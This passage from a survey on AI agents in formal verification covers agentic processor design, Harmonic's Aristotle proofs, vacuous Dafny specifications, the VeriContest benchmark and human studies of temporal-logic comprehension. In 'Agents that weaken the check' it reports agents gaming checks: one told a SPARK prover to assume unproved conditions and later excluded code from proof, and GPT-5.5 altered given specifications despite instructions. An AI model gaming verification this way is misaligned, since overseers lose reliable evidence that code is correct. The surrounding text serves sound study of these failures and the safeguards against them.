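*Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) shows how missing intent can affect a whole processor. An agent designed several processors, including a 32-bit RISC-V processor and a simple one similar to LEGv8, a teaching architecture. It worked from a *blueprint*, a JSON file that lists the components, their connections and their data widths. The architect could write the blueprint or have the agent draft it from a prompt. Some blueprints were more than 1,300 lines long.

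For each component, the agent wrote SystemVerilog code and tests. If a component failed a syntax check or a test, the agent proposed a fix and waited for the architect's approval. After a set number of failed attempts, such as three, the architect could edit the code directly. Once the components worked, the agent connected them and compared the processor, cycle by cycle, with a Python model of what each instruction should do.

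The agent's first blueprints often gave contradictory sizes or left out the *instruction set*, which lists the commands a processor understands and the bit pattern for each. As a result, different components used different patterns for the same instruction. For example, if the decoder sends `01` for addition but the arithmetic unit reads `01` as subtraction, the processor will subtract when it should add, even though each component can pass tests that follow its own convention.

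Mohammed fixed this by putting one table of instructions in the blueprint and regenerating the code and tests from it. In the revised process, the architect resolves missing or ambiguous definitions before the agent continues. Some gaps appeared only near the end. The instruction memory had no program file to load, and adding one revealed that some components expected data of different widths.

Each processor took roughly a million tokens, and the LEGv8-style one ran on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure. The case study shows that a detailed, machine-readable specification can omit something essential, but without a comparison group it can't show how much time the architect saved. The blueprint mostly describes the processor's structure, and the evidence about its behaviour came from tests. Mohammed suggests having future agents write SystemVerilog Assertions so that formal tools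 can check more than the tested cases.

Researchers at the universities of Oxford and Cambridge developed a method to prove that another processor, CHERIoT-Ibex, behaves identically to its formal specification. This is a much stronger result than a set of separate assertions, but it requires a formal definition of the whole instruction set, which Mohammed's first blueprints lacked.

### Harmonic's hardware proofs

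In October 2026, the AI company Harmonic extended Aristotle, its system for mathematical proofs, to Verilog and C. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle* page, a compiler that doesn't use AI translates the code into Lean, along with any assertions the engineers have written. If an engineer describes a property in English, a model writes the theorem. Aristotle then searches for a proof, and Lean checks every step. Each property comes back as proved, with a list of assumptions; refuted, with a counterexample the engineer can run; or unresolved.

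Writing the handshake assertion by hand is safer than having a model translate it from English, because the compiler translates `##[1:3]` the same way every time. The sentence "every request is acknowledged within three cycles" leaves unclear whether an acknowledgement in the same cycle as the request counts. The model could translate this either way, and Lean would accept a valid proof of either version.

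Harmonic reports that Aristotle found bugs that take 110,000 cycles to reach, in the hardest part of a chip design by Tensordyne. A search that extends runs one cycle at a time would need 110,000 steps to find them. A proof can avoid this search by using an invariant, such as the property that no request to the memory controller is ever overdue. If a step of the proof fails, the reason it fails can point to a bug that simulation would rarely reach.

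Jonathan Ko, a verification engineer at Tensordyne, adds that designers get immediate feedback while they write RTL. Aristotle also compares the company's written specifications with the RTL and flags ambiguities. Flagging them could be as useful as the proofs, because an engineer can settle what the specification means before anyone writes an assertion. But this is a customer testimonial on the seller's website, and it doesn't count false alarms or missed bugs.

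EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* describes work at DIII-D, a fusion research facility in San Diego. Aristotle found several rare errors in Verilog code that a diagnostic system was already using. In a separate four-hour exercise, it recreated a C program from a research paper and a 254-word prompt, wrote a Verilog version, and proved that the two give bit-for-bit identical results. The proof rules out translation errors between C and Verilog, but if Aristotle misread a formula in the paper, both versions could contain the same mistake.

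*Rtl2lean* (Lyu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) automatically converts SystemVerilog designs into Lean and reuses proved results, which could reduce the manual work of applying proof assistants to existing chips.

### Designing a chip and its software together

Companies usually develop a chip and its software separately, so each team treats the other's decisions as fixed. *Learning to Formulate* (Ding and Shang, 2026) proposes Formulaic, a process that can change both. An agent writes a *template*, which describes a family of designs and the conditions under which they are correct. A solver searches the family for the fastest design, and a verifier checks that the conditions guarantee correct results.

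A *workload contract* states which inputs the system must handle and which results are acceptable, including the permitted numerical error. Because the contract is separate from the templates, the agent cannot remove a requirement by leaving it out of a template.

Their worked example is matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. The program copies pieces of the matrices into slots in fast on-chip memory and loads later pieces while it computes with the current one. If it loads too far ahead, new data can overwrite a slot that slower parts of the program are still reading. Let *S* be the number of slots and *P* the number of pieces the program loads ahead. Let β be 1 if all parts of the program wait for one another after finishing each piece, and 0 if they don't. The design is safe if

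*P* ≤ *S* − 2 + β

| Slots | Furthest safe loading without the extra wait | With the extra wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No safe setting | 0 pieces ahead |
| 2 | 0 pieces ahead | 1 piece ahead |
| 3 | 1 piece ahead | 2 pieces ahead |

Loading one piece ahead with two slots is therefore safe only with the extra wait. A third slot removes the need for that wait but uses more memory. The solver uses the inequality to exclude unsafe designs, and the verifier uses it as a precondition. One proof then covers every design the solver can choose from the template, much as one proof about EverParse covers every format description.

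In a simulation with a small language model, changing the chip and software together reduced the worst-case number of cycles to 42.8% of a reference design's, while the best software-only change reduced it to 93.4%. Ding and Shang tested the parts of Formulaic in separate studies and have not yet run the whole process on one design. They wrote the matrix template by hand, and its proof ignores rounding errors. They checked the results of the agent's own templates on a real NVIDIA chip for selected inputs, but did not prove them correct for all inputs.

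Reusing proofs made verification 2.51 times faster on a planned series of refinements, but only 1.25 times faster on edits an agent actually made. Proofs will probably still take noticeable time if agents keep changing the design.

### What engineers still specify

Engineers still have to decide which behaviours matter and how much freedom a design has. In Formulaic, a person sets the workload, the permitted error and the limits on chip area and power. Among the systems in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, SuperSAGA relies on verification plans that people have reviewed, and AutoSVA2 requires engineers to audit and refine its assertions. Saarthi, a multi-agent system, requests human help when its agents can't resolve a problem. Reviewers also have to read the resulting assertions correctly, and experiments on temporal logic suggest this is difficult.

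Another task is to specify what a circuit may expect from its surroundings. An engineer could settle the question of several requests sharing one acknowledgement by assuming that the processor never sends a new request while one is outstanding:

```systemverilog
assume property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
  req |=> (!req until_with ack));
```

After a request, `req` must stay low from the next cycle through the cycle with the acknowledgement. When this rule is written with `assume`, the model checker ignores any run that breaks it. If the real processor sends requests back to back, the proof doesn't apply to those runs and can miss a bug. The engineer should therefore check the same property on the processor, using `assert` instead of `assume`.

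## An audit of verified code whose specifications say little

Chip teams can plant bugs to find out how much their assertions catch. Research on verified software often reports only the share of programs that the verifier accepted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found that this share can be close to 100% when hardly any of the programs have a postcondition. They break "verified" into three questions:

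1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the program's contract refer to the separate specification?
3. Does the specification capture the request?

### The maximum of a list

Suppose someone asks for the largest number in a list, and a model writes a specification in one file and a program in another. The specification file defines a *predicate*, a named condition that is either true or false:

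```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= result
}
```

The result must be in the list, and nothing in the list may be larger. This is a good specification, but it has no effect until a contract uses it. Here is an illustrative version of the paper's first example, in which the program never does:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
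{ result := 0; }
```

Dafny accepts this program even though it returns 0 for [5,3,7]. Without a postcondition, Dafny checks only basic properties, such as whether the code is well formed and always finishes.

Adding `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)` would make Dafny reject the program. The contract in the paper's second example includes that line, but the model has weakened the predicate to `result >= 0`. Returning 0 satisfies it, so Dafny accepts the program again.

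Vempaty and colleagues automated the second question. Their check requires at least one `ensures` clause to name a predicate or function from the specification file. It takes less than a hundredth of a second because it only reads the structure of the code. It can also be wrong in both directions:

| Postcondition | Passes the reference check? | Rules out 0 for `[5,3,7]`? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
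| `MaxCorrect`, weakened to `result >= 0` | Yes | No |
| The full condition, written directly after `ensures` | No | Yes |
| `MaxCorrect` with the full condition | Yes | Yes |

A missing reference therefore doesn't prove that a contract is empty. The check enforces a convention about where to put the specification, which makes it easier for people to find and review.

### What the audit found

The team applied the check to a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and software converts it to Python. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced the method with Claude Opus 4.7 and generated ten programs for each problem in three benchmarks:

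| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Share that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that refer to a named specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The 5.3% figure is more informative than the 1.9% figure, because a postcondition can be useful without referring to another file. Dafny had no postcondition to prove for the other 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs.

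The prompt probably explains much of this. Its worked example, which the team copied unchanged from the original method, has no postcondition. Instead, it puts tests in `expect` statements such as `expect m == 7`. Dafny assumes that these conditions hold during the proof, and the program checks them only when it runs. Opus 4.7 followed the example, so the audit doesn't show that the model can't write postconditions or would omit them if asked to include them.

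The audit shows that a high acceptance rate can be weak evidence that programs are correct. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed HumanEval+, a stricter set of tests than HumanEval, so at least 355 of the 1,625 programs that Dafny accepted failed it. On HumanEval itself, 80.2% of programs with a postcondition passed, compared with 94.2% of those without one. The model may have written more postconditions for harder problems, and the study didn't compare programs with and without them on the same problems, so this gap doesn't show that postconditions harm code.

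Vempaty and colleagues also audited their own system, VCG, in which seven agents plan, specify, write and prove a program. In an early internal audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the reference check. The team then built the check into VCG, so every verified component it now delivers refers to its specification. They ran hidden tests on the Rust programs in which VCG had verified every component:

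| Benchmark | Fully verified programs | Failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| LeetCode problems from VeriContest | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

Weak specifications are a likely cause, but the failures could also come from the conversion to Rust, the test software or mistakes in the tests. The study doesn't separate these causes.

Tests also don't reveal a weak contract when the program happens to work. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed the tests, only 535, or 40.7%, also had preconditions and postconditions that passed the benchmark's own checks. This is the more worrying result for anyone who plans to read the contract instead of the code. A later change could break the other programs without violating their contracts.

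Vempaty and colleagues want developers to report at least one of the two further checks alongside the acceptance rate, and ideally both. Developers who report only one should choose the check of what the specification accepts and rejects, because an agent can pass the reference check by naming a predicate that is always true.

### Testing a specification before the code exists

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, proposed a check that needs only a few examples of correct inputs and outputs. A sound specification should accept all of them. A complete one should also reject the same inputs paired with altered outputs, so

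completeness score = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried

Lahiri's main example is the request to find the elements that two lists share. GPT-4's contract, with the variables renamed, was:

```dafny
ensures forall v :: v in result ==>
  InArray(a, v) && InArray(b, v)
ensures forall m, n :: 0 <= m < n < |result| ==>
  result[m] != result[n]
```

The contract requires everything in the result to be in both inputs, with no repeats. The dataset's creators had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it because it doesn't require the result to include every element the inputs share. Changing the first `==>` to `<==>` adds that requirement.

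For the inputs [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the shared elements are 4 and 5. The original contract scored 0.6 in Lahiri's test because it accepted [4] and [5] as answers. These five altered outputs would produce that score:

| Output | Contract with `==>` | Contract with `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| `[4,5]` (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| `[4]` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `[5]` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `[4,5,6]` | Rejects | Rejects |
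| `[4,7,5]` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `[9,4,5]` | Rejects | Rejects |
| Completeness score | 3/5 = 0.6 | 5/5 = 1 |

Some contracts can't run as ordinary code, for example because they make a statement about every integer. Lahiri's tool therefore uses Dafny's verifier. It replaces the program with a stand-in that fixes the inputs and returns one chosen output. In simplified form:

```dafny
{
  assume a[..] == [3,4,5,6] && b[..] == [5,7,4,10];
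  result := [4];
}
```

If Dafny can prove the contract for this stand-in, the contract accepts it [4]. If the proof fails, the contract probably rejects it, although the solver may have failed to find a valid proof. To reduce the risk of mistaking a solver failure for a rejection, Lahiri tries altered outputs only after Dafny has proved the contract for the correct ones. The two proofs differ in a single value, so a solver that can complete one should usually be able to complete the other.

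The tool could check 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications, and its scores mostly agreed with the human labels. For example, both the tool and the human labelers rejected the specification for the duplicates request, where GPT-4 had kept one copy of each number. The tool also found at least two more contracts that were labeled "strong" but were too weak. One, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so for [1,4] it would accept 1,000 as well as 3.

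In three cases, the specification was fine but the test was wrong. In one, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. The method depends on correct examples, so a user would have to check them, as in TiCoder.

Many of the other 89 specifications were too complicated for the tool's simple text processing, but some were difficult for the verifier itself. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the verifier has to rule out every smaller number that might divide it, and solvers don't do this reliably without help. Another weakness is that Lahiri's tool altered outputs at random, such as by dropping an element, whereas Lahiri's 2026 article calls for alterations that resemble the mistakes people and models actually make.

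### VeriContest

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, each with a Verus specification and a proof. To produce realistic incorrect outputs, a model wrote five subtly broken versions of each correct program, with faults such as a missed edge case. Another tool made small changes to the code, and the remaining incorrect outputs came from random changes to the outputs themselves. A typical problem has about 270 correct input-output pairs and 2,600 incorrect ones.

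A program called Post2Exe turns each postcondition into Rust code and runs it on these pairs. The code should accept the correct outputs and reject the others. Post2Exe could convert 85% of the benchmark's postconditions, and experts reviewed the rest by hand. Harder problems were more likely to need manual review because their specifications used more complicated logic.

Experts had already corrected 45 of the benchmark's own specifications when Post2Exe found 60 more with incomplete postconditions. One was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list and returns [-1,-1] if the number is absent. Its postcondition accepted [-9,-8], which can't be positions in any list. Further manual review brought the total to 132 corrected specifications, or 13.1% of the benchmark.

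Another correction also replaced `==>` with `<==>`. The task is to find how many large and small burgers would use up a given supply of tomato and cheese slices. A large burger needs four tomato slices, a small one needs two, and each needs one slice of cheese. With 16 tomato slices and 7 cheese slices, the answer is one large burger and six small ones. The original contract required a solution to exist whenever the function returned two numbers, but it didn't require the function to return two numbers whenever a solution existed, so a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Two experts initially disagreed about whether this specification was acceptable.

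Xie and colleagues then gave ten models one attempt at each task. The two best at writing specifications were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code from the description | 97.51% | 95.43% |
| Write the specification from the description | 57.16% | 27.24% |
| Write the proof, given the specification and code | 13.82% | 12.52% |
| Write all three from the description | 6.76% | 3.58% |

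An earlier version of the benchmark, with 946 problems, gave GPT-5.5 a score of 5.29% on the last task.

Many of the failed specifications had syntax errors, which are harmless because the verifier rejects them. The dangerous specifications are valid but wrong. Based on the paper's breakdown of errors, GPT-5.5 wrote one of these for about 12% of all problems, and Opus 4.7 did for about 37%.

On the problem about positions in a sorted list, Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program and proved that it met its contract, but the only postcondition was `result.len() == 2`, which any two numbers would satisfy. GPT-5.5 wrote a much more informative contract for the same problem but failed to prove it. An evaluation that counted only accepted proofs would have scored the nearly empty contract higher.

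Models also wrote worse code when given a formal specification. GPT-5.5 solved 97.51% of the problems from the description alone, 84.49% from the description and specification together, and 77.44% from the specification alone. Some of these failures came from copying specification-only Verus notation into the program. At least for these models, the specification was more useful for checking code than as instructions for writing it.

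### Newer models can write the proofs

Proofs have since become much less of an obstacle. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the specifications and programs for 1,007 problems into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, and a typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. GPT-6.1 Sol was tested on ten of the theorems and proved every one, for about $0.40 each.

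These results aren't directly comparable with the 13.82%, because the agents could submit each proof up to 40 times and revise it after errors. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 had also improved with feedback, from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten. In a closer comparison, Serbanuta and colleagues used the benchmark's own Verus task and gave Opus 5.5 ten attempts at each of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 49, including 18 on the first attempt. The model may have seen the published Verus proofs during training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

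The experiment supplied every specification, so it doesn't show whether newer models write better ones. Serbanuta and colleagues build verification tools commercially, and they don't yet know how well the results will carry over to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specification from scratch. If nearly every proof succeeds, the acceptance rate also becomes less useful for comparing systems, because they then differ mainly in what they proved.

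### Agents that weaken the check

The agent that bypassed weak checks in *The Prover Is the Judge* was writing encryption and network software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language. The prover eventually established 49,280 conditions. At one point, the agent couldn't prove some conditions, so it told the prover to assume them. The human supervisor noticed and added a rule against this. The agent later excluded many pieces of code from the proof instead. A complete ban on exclusions wouldn't work, because code that communicates with the operating system sometimes has to stay outside the proof.

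Models in VeriContest also changed the specification or the code they were given, despite instructions not to. GPT-5.5 did so in 36% of its failed proof attempts. Xie and colleagues rejected these attempts automatically and ran Verus in a mode that forbids unproved assumptions. Serbanuta and colleagues used similar safeguards. The agent could fill in only the proof, the theorem had to stay identical to the original, and Lean had to confirm that the proof used no extra assumptions.

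These safeguards work well when the specification is fixed and sound. They don't help if it omits something important. In the SPARK study, the agent wrote part of SSH, a protocol for secure connections. The two computers derive their keys from several values in a fixed order:

| | Order of the values |
|---|---|
| SSH standard | *K*, *H*, *X*, session ID |
| Agent's program | *K*, *X*, *H*, session ID |

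The prover accepted the program because it had checked this part only for run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array. No condition specified the order of the values. The connection appeared to start normally because the opening steps didn't use the derived keys. The fault became apparent when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

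The study is still good evidence for using agents with provers. Two encryption schemes and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model costs. But most of the collection, including all its network protocols, was proved only to be free of run-time errors, and the total of 49,280 proved conditions doesn't show this.

### A proof about a model of the code

In September 2026, Boris Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise parts of the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building AI agents. Claude used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a notation for the ways a system can change over time. It found real bugs, including race conditions. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2026), in *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?*, call the work a great showcase but point out that TLA+ checks a model of the software rather than the software itself. TLA+'s main checker also explores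 only finite cases, such as a system with three servers instead of any number.

Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, replied that a proof of this kind depends on the model matching the code and the theorem expressing what people want from the code, and that the proof checker can't confirm either. When Claude reads a program and describes it in Lean, it may leave out an error or assume that two events never overlap. Lean will then check the proof against Claude's description rather than the program itself.

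One example comes from SysMoBench, a benchmark in which models describe real systems in TLA+. ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, lets servers vote for a leader. If server A votes for B and then switches to C, the real program replaces the first vote with the second. One model's description kept both votes, so a proof about that description could count a vote that A had withdrawn. Across the leading models, the descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code.

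A faulty description does less harm when developers are searching for bugs, because they can check each report against the real code. If they rely on a proof instead, the same fault could hide a bug that nobody then looks for.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code with ordinary software that follows fixed rules. Engineers can prove such a translator correct, or at least fix a faulty rule once and have the fix apply to every program. They can also run the original program and its translation on the same inputs and compare the results. Serbanuta and colleagues did this for 105 VeriContest programs, and the two versions agreed on all 19,555 test cases. Anthropic's library proofs are about the compiled program, so they don't depend on a translation from source code.

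Even a perfect description of the code leaves the theorem itself open to error. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, which tests how faithfully models translate mathematics into Lean. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. The benchmark deliberately gave the answer as 51 and asked for a translation of the false claim. A model called Kimina wrote:

```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
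```

The symbol `ℕ` makes x a natural number, so 3ˣ can be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, but never 5. The theorem's condition can therefore never hold, so Lean can prove the false conclusion, just as Verus accepts any code under a contradictory precondition. FaithformBench found similar silent changes in every specially trained translation model it tested.

Runtime Verification sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe they still need experts. But the evidence that Tolmach and Klaus cite comes from other groups. In one study, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean, and 89.5% of its statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty Verus specifications, so a second model's approval is weak evidence that a contract is right. PDD Kit asks people to approve the intent first, and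 other tools translate the contract back into English.

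## Experiments on whether people can read formal specifications

Anyone who approves a specification has to understand what it allows. Several experiments have tested whether people can understand specifications written in *temporal logic*, a family of notations for stating how a system may behave over time. The family includes SystemVerilog Assertions, and roboticists use temporal logic to tell robots where to go and what to avoid.

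### A light that should come on once

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) treats a run of a system as an endless sequence of states. It adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `always x` | x holds now and in every later state |
| `eventually x` | x holds now or in at least one later state |
| `after x` | x holds in the next state |
| `x until y` | y holds now or later, and x holds in every state before that |

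The order of the operators changes the meaning. A red light that blinks forever satisfies `always (eventually Red)`, because it always comes on again, but not `eventually (always Red)`, which requires it to stay on from some point onward.

Here is a formula that people easily misread:

```text
eventually (Red and after (always (not Red)))
```

It seems to require the red light to be on in exactly one state. But this sequence satisfies it too:

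| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | off | on | off | on | off |

The formula holds even though the light was also on in state 2, because in state 4 the light is on and never comes on again. `eventually` can refer to any later time the light is on, and the mistake is to assume that it refers to the first. A correct version is `(not Red) until (Red and after (always (not Red)))`, which also requires the light to be off in every state before the one where it is on.

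### What students and researchers got wrong

For *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues received the faulty formula from a researcher who already knew LTL. Four answers from researchers and those of 15 students relied on the same assumption about `eventually`. The team began the project after two members heard a roboticist explain LTL incorrectly at a research talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed the mistake.

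In the first of four rounds, 90 students wrote questions for one another, and software favoured the questions that produced disagreement. The team used the most revealing questions in the later rounds. Participants translated short formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether particular sequences satisfied a formula.

| Round | Participants | Wrong translations into English | Wrong translations into LTL |
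|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 3 | 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 4 | 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out `always`. For "whenever the red light is on, the green light is on", someone might write `Red => Green`, which applies only to the first state. Across the three rounds, 64 of the 398 formulas had an error involving `always`.

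People also read an `always` into formulas that lacked one. They took `Red => after (after (after Red))` to be a rule about every time the light is on, although it applies only to the first state. If a model leaves out `always` when writing a formula, a reviewer may mentally supply it and approve a rule that doesn't apply after the first state.

Half the students in the second round and nine of the eleven in the fourth wrongly thought that `x until y` allows x to continue forever without y ever happening. The `strong` keyword that GPT-4o left out of its queue assertion adds the requirement these students missed, that the awaited event must eventually happen. Others thought that x has to stop when y begins. Greenman and colleagues seem to have made a mistake about `until` themselves when they describe `(always Red) until (not Red)` as impossible to satisfy. Under the usual definition, a light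 that is off in the first state satisfies it, because `not Red` already holds and `until` requires nothing more.

Some errors came from the notation's resemblance to English. In Electrum, the version of LTL that the students used, a space between two conditions counted as "and". For a light that turns off and then on again, one answer was:

```text
always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)
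```

In English, "after" joins two events, but Electrum's `after` applies only to what follows it. Electrum treated the formula's two parts as joined by an implicit "and", so the formula required the light to be both on and off in every state, which is impossible. The maintainers of Alloy, the modelling language that Electrum extends, agreed to treat only line breaks as an implicit "and", so this formula would now produce a syntax error.

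Writing formulas is harder than reading them partly because the writer has to supply whatever the English leaves out, such as how long a rule applies and which state each condition refers to. A reader can often answer correctly by translating word for word. Turning `Red until Green` into "red is on until green is on" is correct but doesn't show understanding, so the reading scores may be too high. The writing scores may be slightly too low, because 18 of the second round's formulas were correct under another sensible interpretation of the English.

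An AI system that writes the formulas therefore takes over the more error-prone task. But even researchers still made errors reading formulas with only a few symbols. Working engineers might do better, since all the students came from one course at one university and participants were not supposed to use a tool to check what a formula meant.

### Judging a specification for capture the flag

A reviewer also has to decide whether a specification is good enough, which takes more than translating it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could do this, using 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The participants saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's movements, written in *signal temporal logic* (STL), which adds numbers and time limits to temporal logic. The blue team had to avoid the red players, who stood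 still, and bring a flag home. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win.

Here is an illustrative specification, written in words instead of symbols:

```text
always, from step 0 to 20: blue is more than one square from red
and eventually, from step 0 to 20: blue is at the flag
```

This specification allows a plan that fetches the flag and brings it home, which wins. It is invalid because it also allows a plan that walks to the flag and stays there, which loses. The reviewer has to look for a losing plan that the rules allow, because finding one winning plan doesn't show that the specification is valid.

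Each participant judged whether each of 30 specifications was valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because it allowed the blue team to lose. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants saw the specifications in three formats:

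- **Formula:** the usual mathematical symbols.
- **Text:** English words in place of the symbols, with one condition per line and indentation to show how they fit together.
- **Decision tree:** a diagram that branches according to whether each condition holds.

People tended to prefer the English text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't explain most of the errors. Even when reading English, participants had to work out which plans the rules allowed.

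Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The experienced participants were very confident, whether they were right or wrong, to about the same degree. A reviewer's confidence would therefore have been a poor guide to which approvals to recheck.

The participants were also biased towards approval. They usually recognised valid specifications but misjudged most of those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found a winning plan. They found a similar pattern in Greenman's data, where students had more trouble recognising sequences that broke a formula than ones that satisfied it.

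This bias is dangerous because reviews are meant to catch bad specifications. Yet researchers often assume that people can easily interpret formal specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic, and none had tested its own claim with anyone but its authors.

### Asking people to show their work

A natural remedy is to make people explore what a specification allows before they judge it. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a similar game, where a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to its opponents. Participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

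One group only had to answer. The other two first had to draw paths on the map that satisfied the specification, either three winning paths to answer "valid" or one losing path to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked each path and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
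| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. This doesn't show an improvement over the 45% in the earlier study, because random guessing would give 50% with the two answer choices here and about 33% with the three in the earlier study. The table leaves out eight people whom the researchers judged to have given up.

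The drawings help explain why the extra work achieved so little. Without feedback, 34% of the paths violated the specification, which shows that many people had misunderstood it. But when a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They understood the rules well enough to find winning paths but missed a losing one. Asking for three winning paths may have drawn attention away from the losing ones.

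One participant took a more promising approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. A reviewer should read a contract the same way, as if the program's author wanted to satisfy its words while defeating its purpose. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to find cases where a program could do this, or having software generate them, much as Kiro does with its scenario questions.

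The follow-up did not find the approval bias again. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The study was small and had a different set of answers, so it doesn't rule out the bias, but the first experiment alone isn't enough to establish it.

Both studies tested people in a single session, and most participants were new to formal methods. Longer practice might help. brownplt's *LTL Tutor* offers exercises that target common misconceptions and adapts them to each learner's answers. Practicing this way is practical for an engineer who reads assertions every week, but it is a lot to ask of someone who wants an agent to build one website.

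### How far the results apply to contracts and tests

The results apply most directly to chip design, because SystemVerilog Assertions also describe sequences of states. People in Greenman's study often assumed that the right side of an implication referred to the next state. In SystemVerilog, the right side starts in the same cycle with `|->` and in the next cycle with `|=>`. This difference moved the memory controller's acknowledgement window by one cycle.

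A software contract usually describes a single call, from its inputs to its result, so the reader has fewer states to track. Readers can still misread implications and overlook missing conditions. Someone who reviews the duplicates contract with `==>` in place of `<==>` might try [1,3,4], see that it satisfies the contract, and approve the contract without considering the empty list. This is the same error as approving a capture-the-flag specification after finding one winning plan.

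Older research on Z, the notation in Farchi's banking example, suggests that time isn't the only difficulty. Siu and colleagues report that Vinter and colleagues found that even people trained in Z sometimes fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification referred to familiar things. A reader of the admin-token contract could make this mistake by relying on what the name `is_admin` suggests instead of what the condition requires. In another study, students in a specification course correctly recognised Z's symbols 89% of the time, but correctly interpreted logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63%.

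Tests avoid much of this difficulty because the reader judges one input and one output. In the TiCoder study, judging tests helped people choose the right program. A well-chosen test can also draw a contract reviewer's attention to a case like the empty list.

### Translating the contract back into English

Another response is to let people keep reading English and have software check it against the formula. Midspiral released a tool called claimcheck in February 2026 that does this for Dafny lemmas, which are statements that Dafny has to prove. It works in two steps:

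1. One model translates the lemma into English without seeing the original requirement.
2. A second model compares the translation with the requirement and either confirms the match or disputes it.

Hiding the requirement from the first model prevents it from describing what the lemma was supposed to mean. If the requirement is that a list contains every shared element, but the lemma only forbids elements that aren't shared, an accurate translation should reveal the difference.

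Socket's *claimcheck* page gives results for 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas, including eight lemmas that the developers deliberately made wrong. Some of these eight were always true, and others had weakened postconditions or covered too few cases.

| Method | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Two separate models | 104 of 108, over three runs (96.3%) |
| One model, which translates before it compares | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
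| Claude Code, which sees everything at once | 25 of 36 (69.4%) |

A tool that confirmed every pair would have scored 28 out of 36, or 77.8%, so Claude Code did worse than automatic approval. The two-model method did much better, at 96.3%, but its errors could still be serious. The three runs included 24 judgements about wrong lemmas. The published total doesn't separate missed wrong lemmas from false alarms, so with four errors, claimcheck could have missed anywhere from none to one in six. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the requirement, because the methods used different models and grouped the lemmas differently.

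Both models in the default setup are versions of Claude, so they may share misunderstandings, and the evaluation doesn't measure how often they do. The first model can also cause a false confirmation on its own. If it misreads `==>` as "if and only if", its English may match the requirement even if the specification doesn't.

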